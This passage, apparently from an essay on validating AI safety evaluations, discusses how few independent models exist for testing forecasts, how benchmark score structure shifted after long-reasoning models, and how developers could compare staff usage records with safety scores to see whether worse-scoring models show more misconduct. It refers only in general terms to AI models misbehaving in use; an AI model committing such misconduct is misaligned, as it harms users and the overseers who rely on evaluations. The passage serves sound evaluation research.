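Researchers can check a forecast against each new model release. If eight developers each released three models a year, a study could cover 80 models in a little over three years. These would still amount to fewer than 80 independent models, and the early results might no longer apply by then. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length arrived. A benchmark's relation to useful work could change just as quickly. Researchers would therefore need to report results by period, which would leave fewer models in each period.

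Releasing more models also wouldn't show how the models that developers reject would behave in public use. Internal use could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's employees tried both versions of Mythos 5 before the company released one of them, and Williams and colleagues had about 120,000 records of OpenAI's staff using its coding tool. A developer could compare records like these with the models' safety scores, including those of some versions it never released. Staff at AI companies are unusual users, so the models' rates of misconduct might differ from those in public use, but the developer could at least check whether the versions with worse scores behaved worse.
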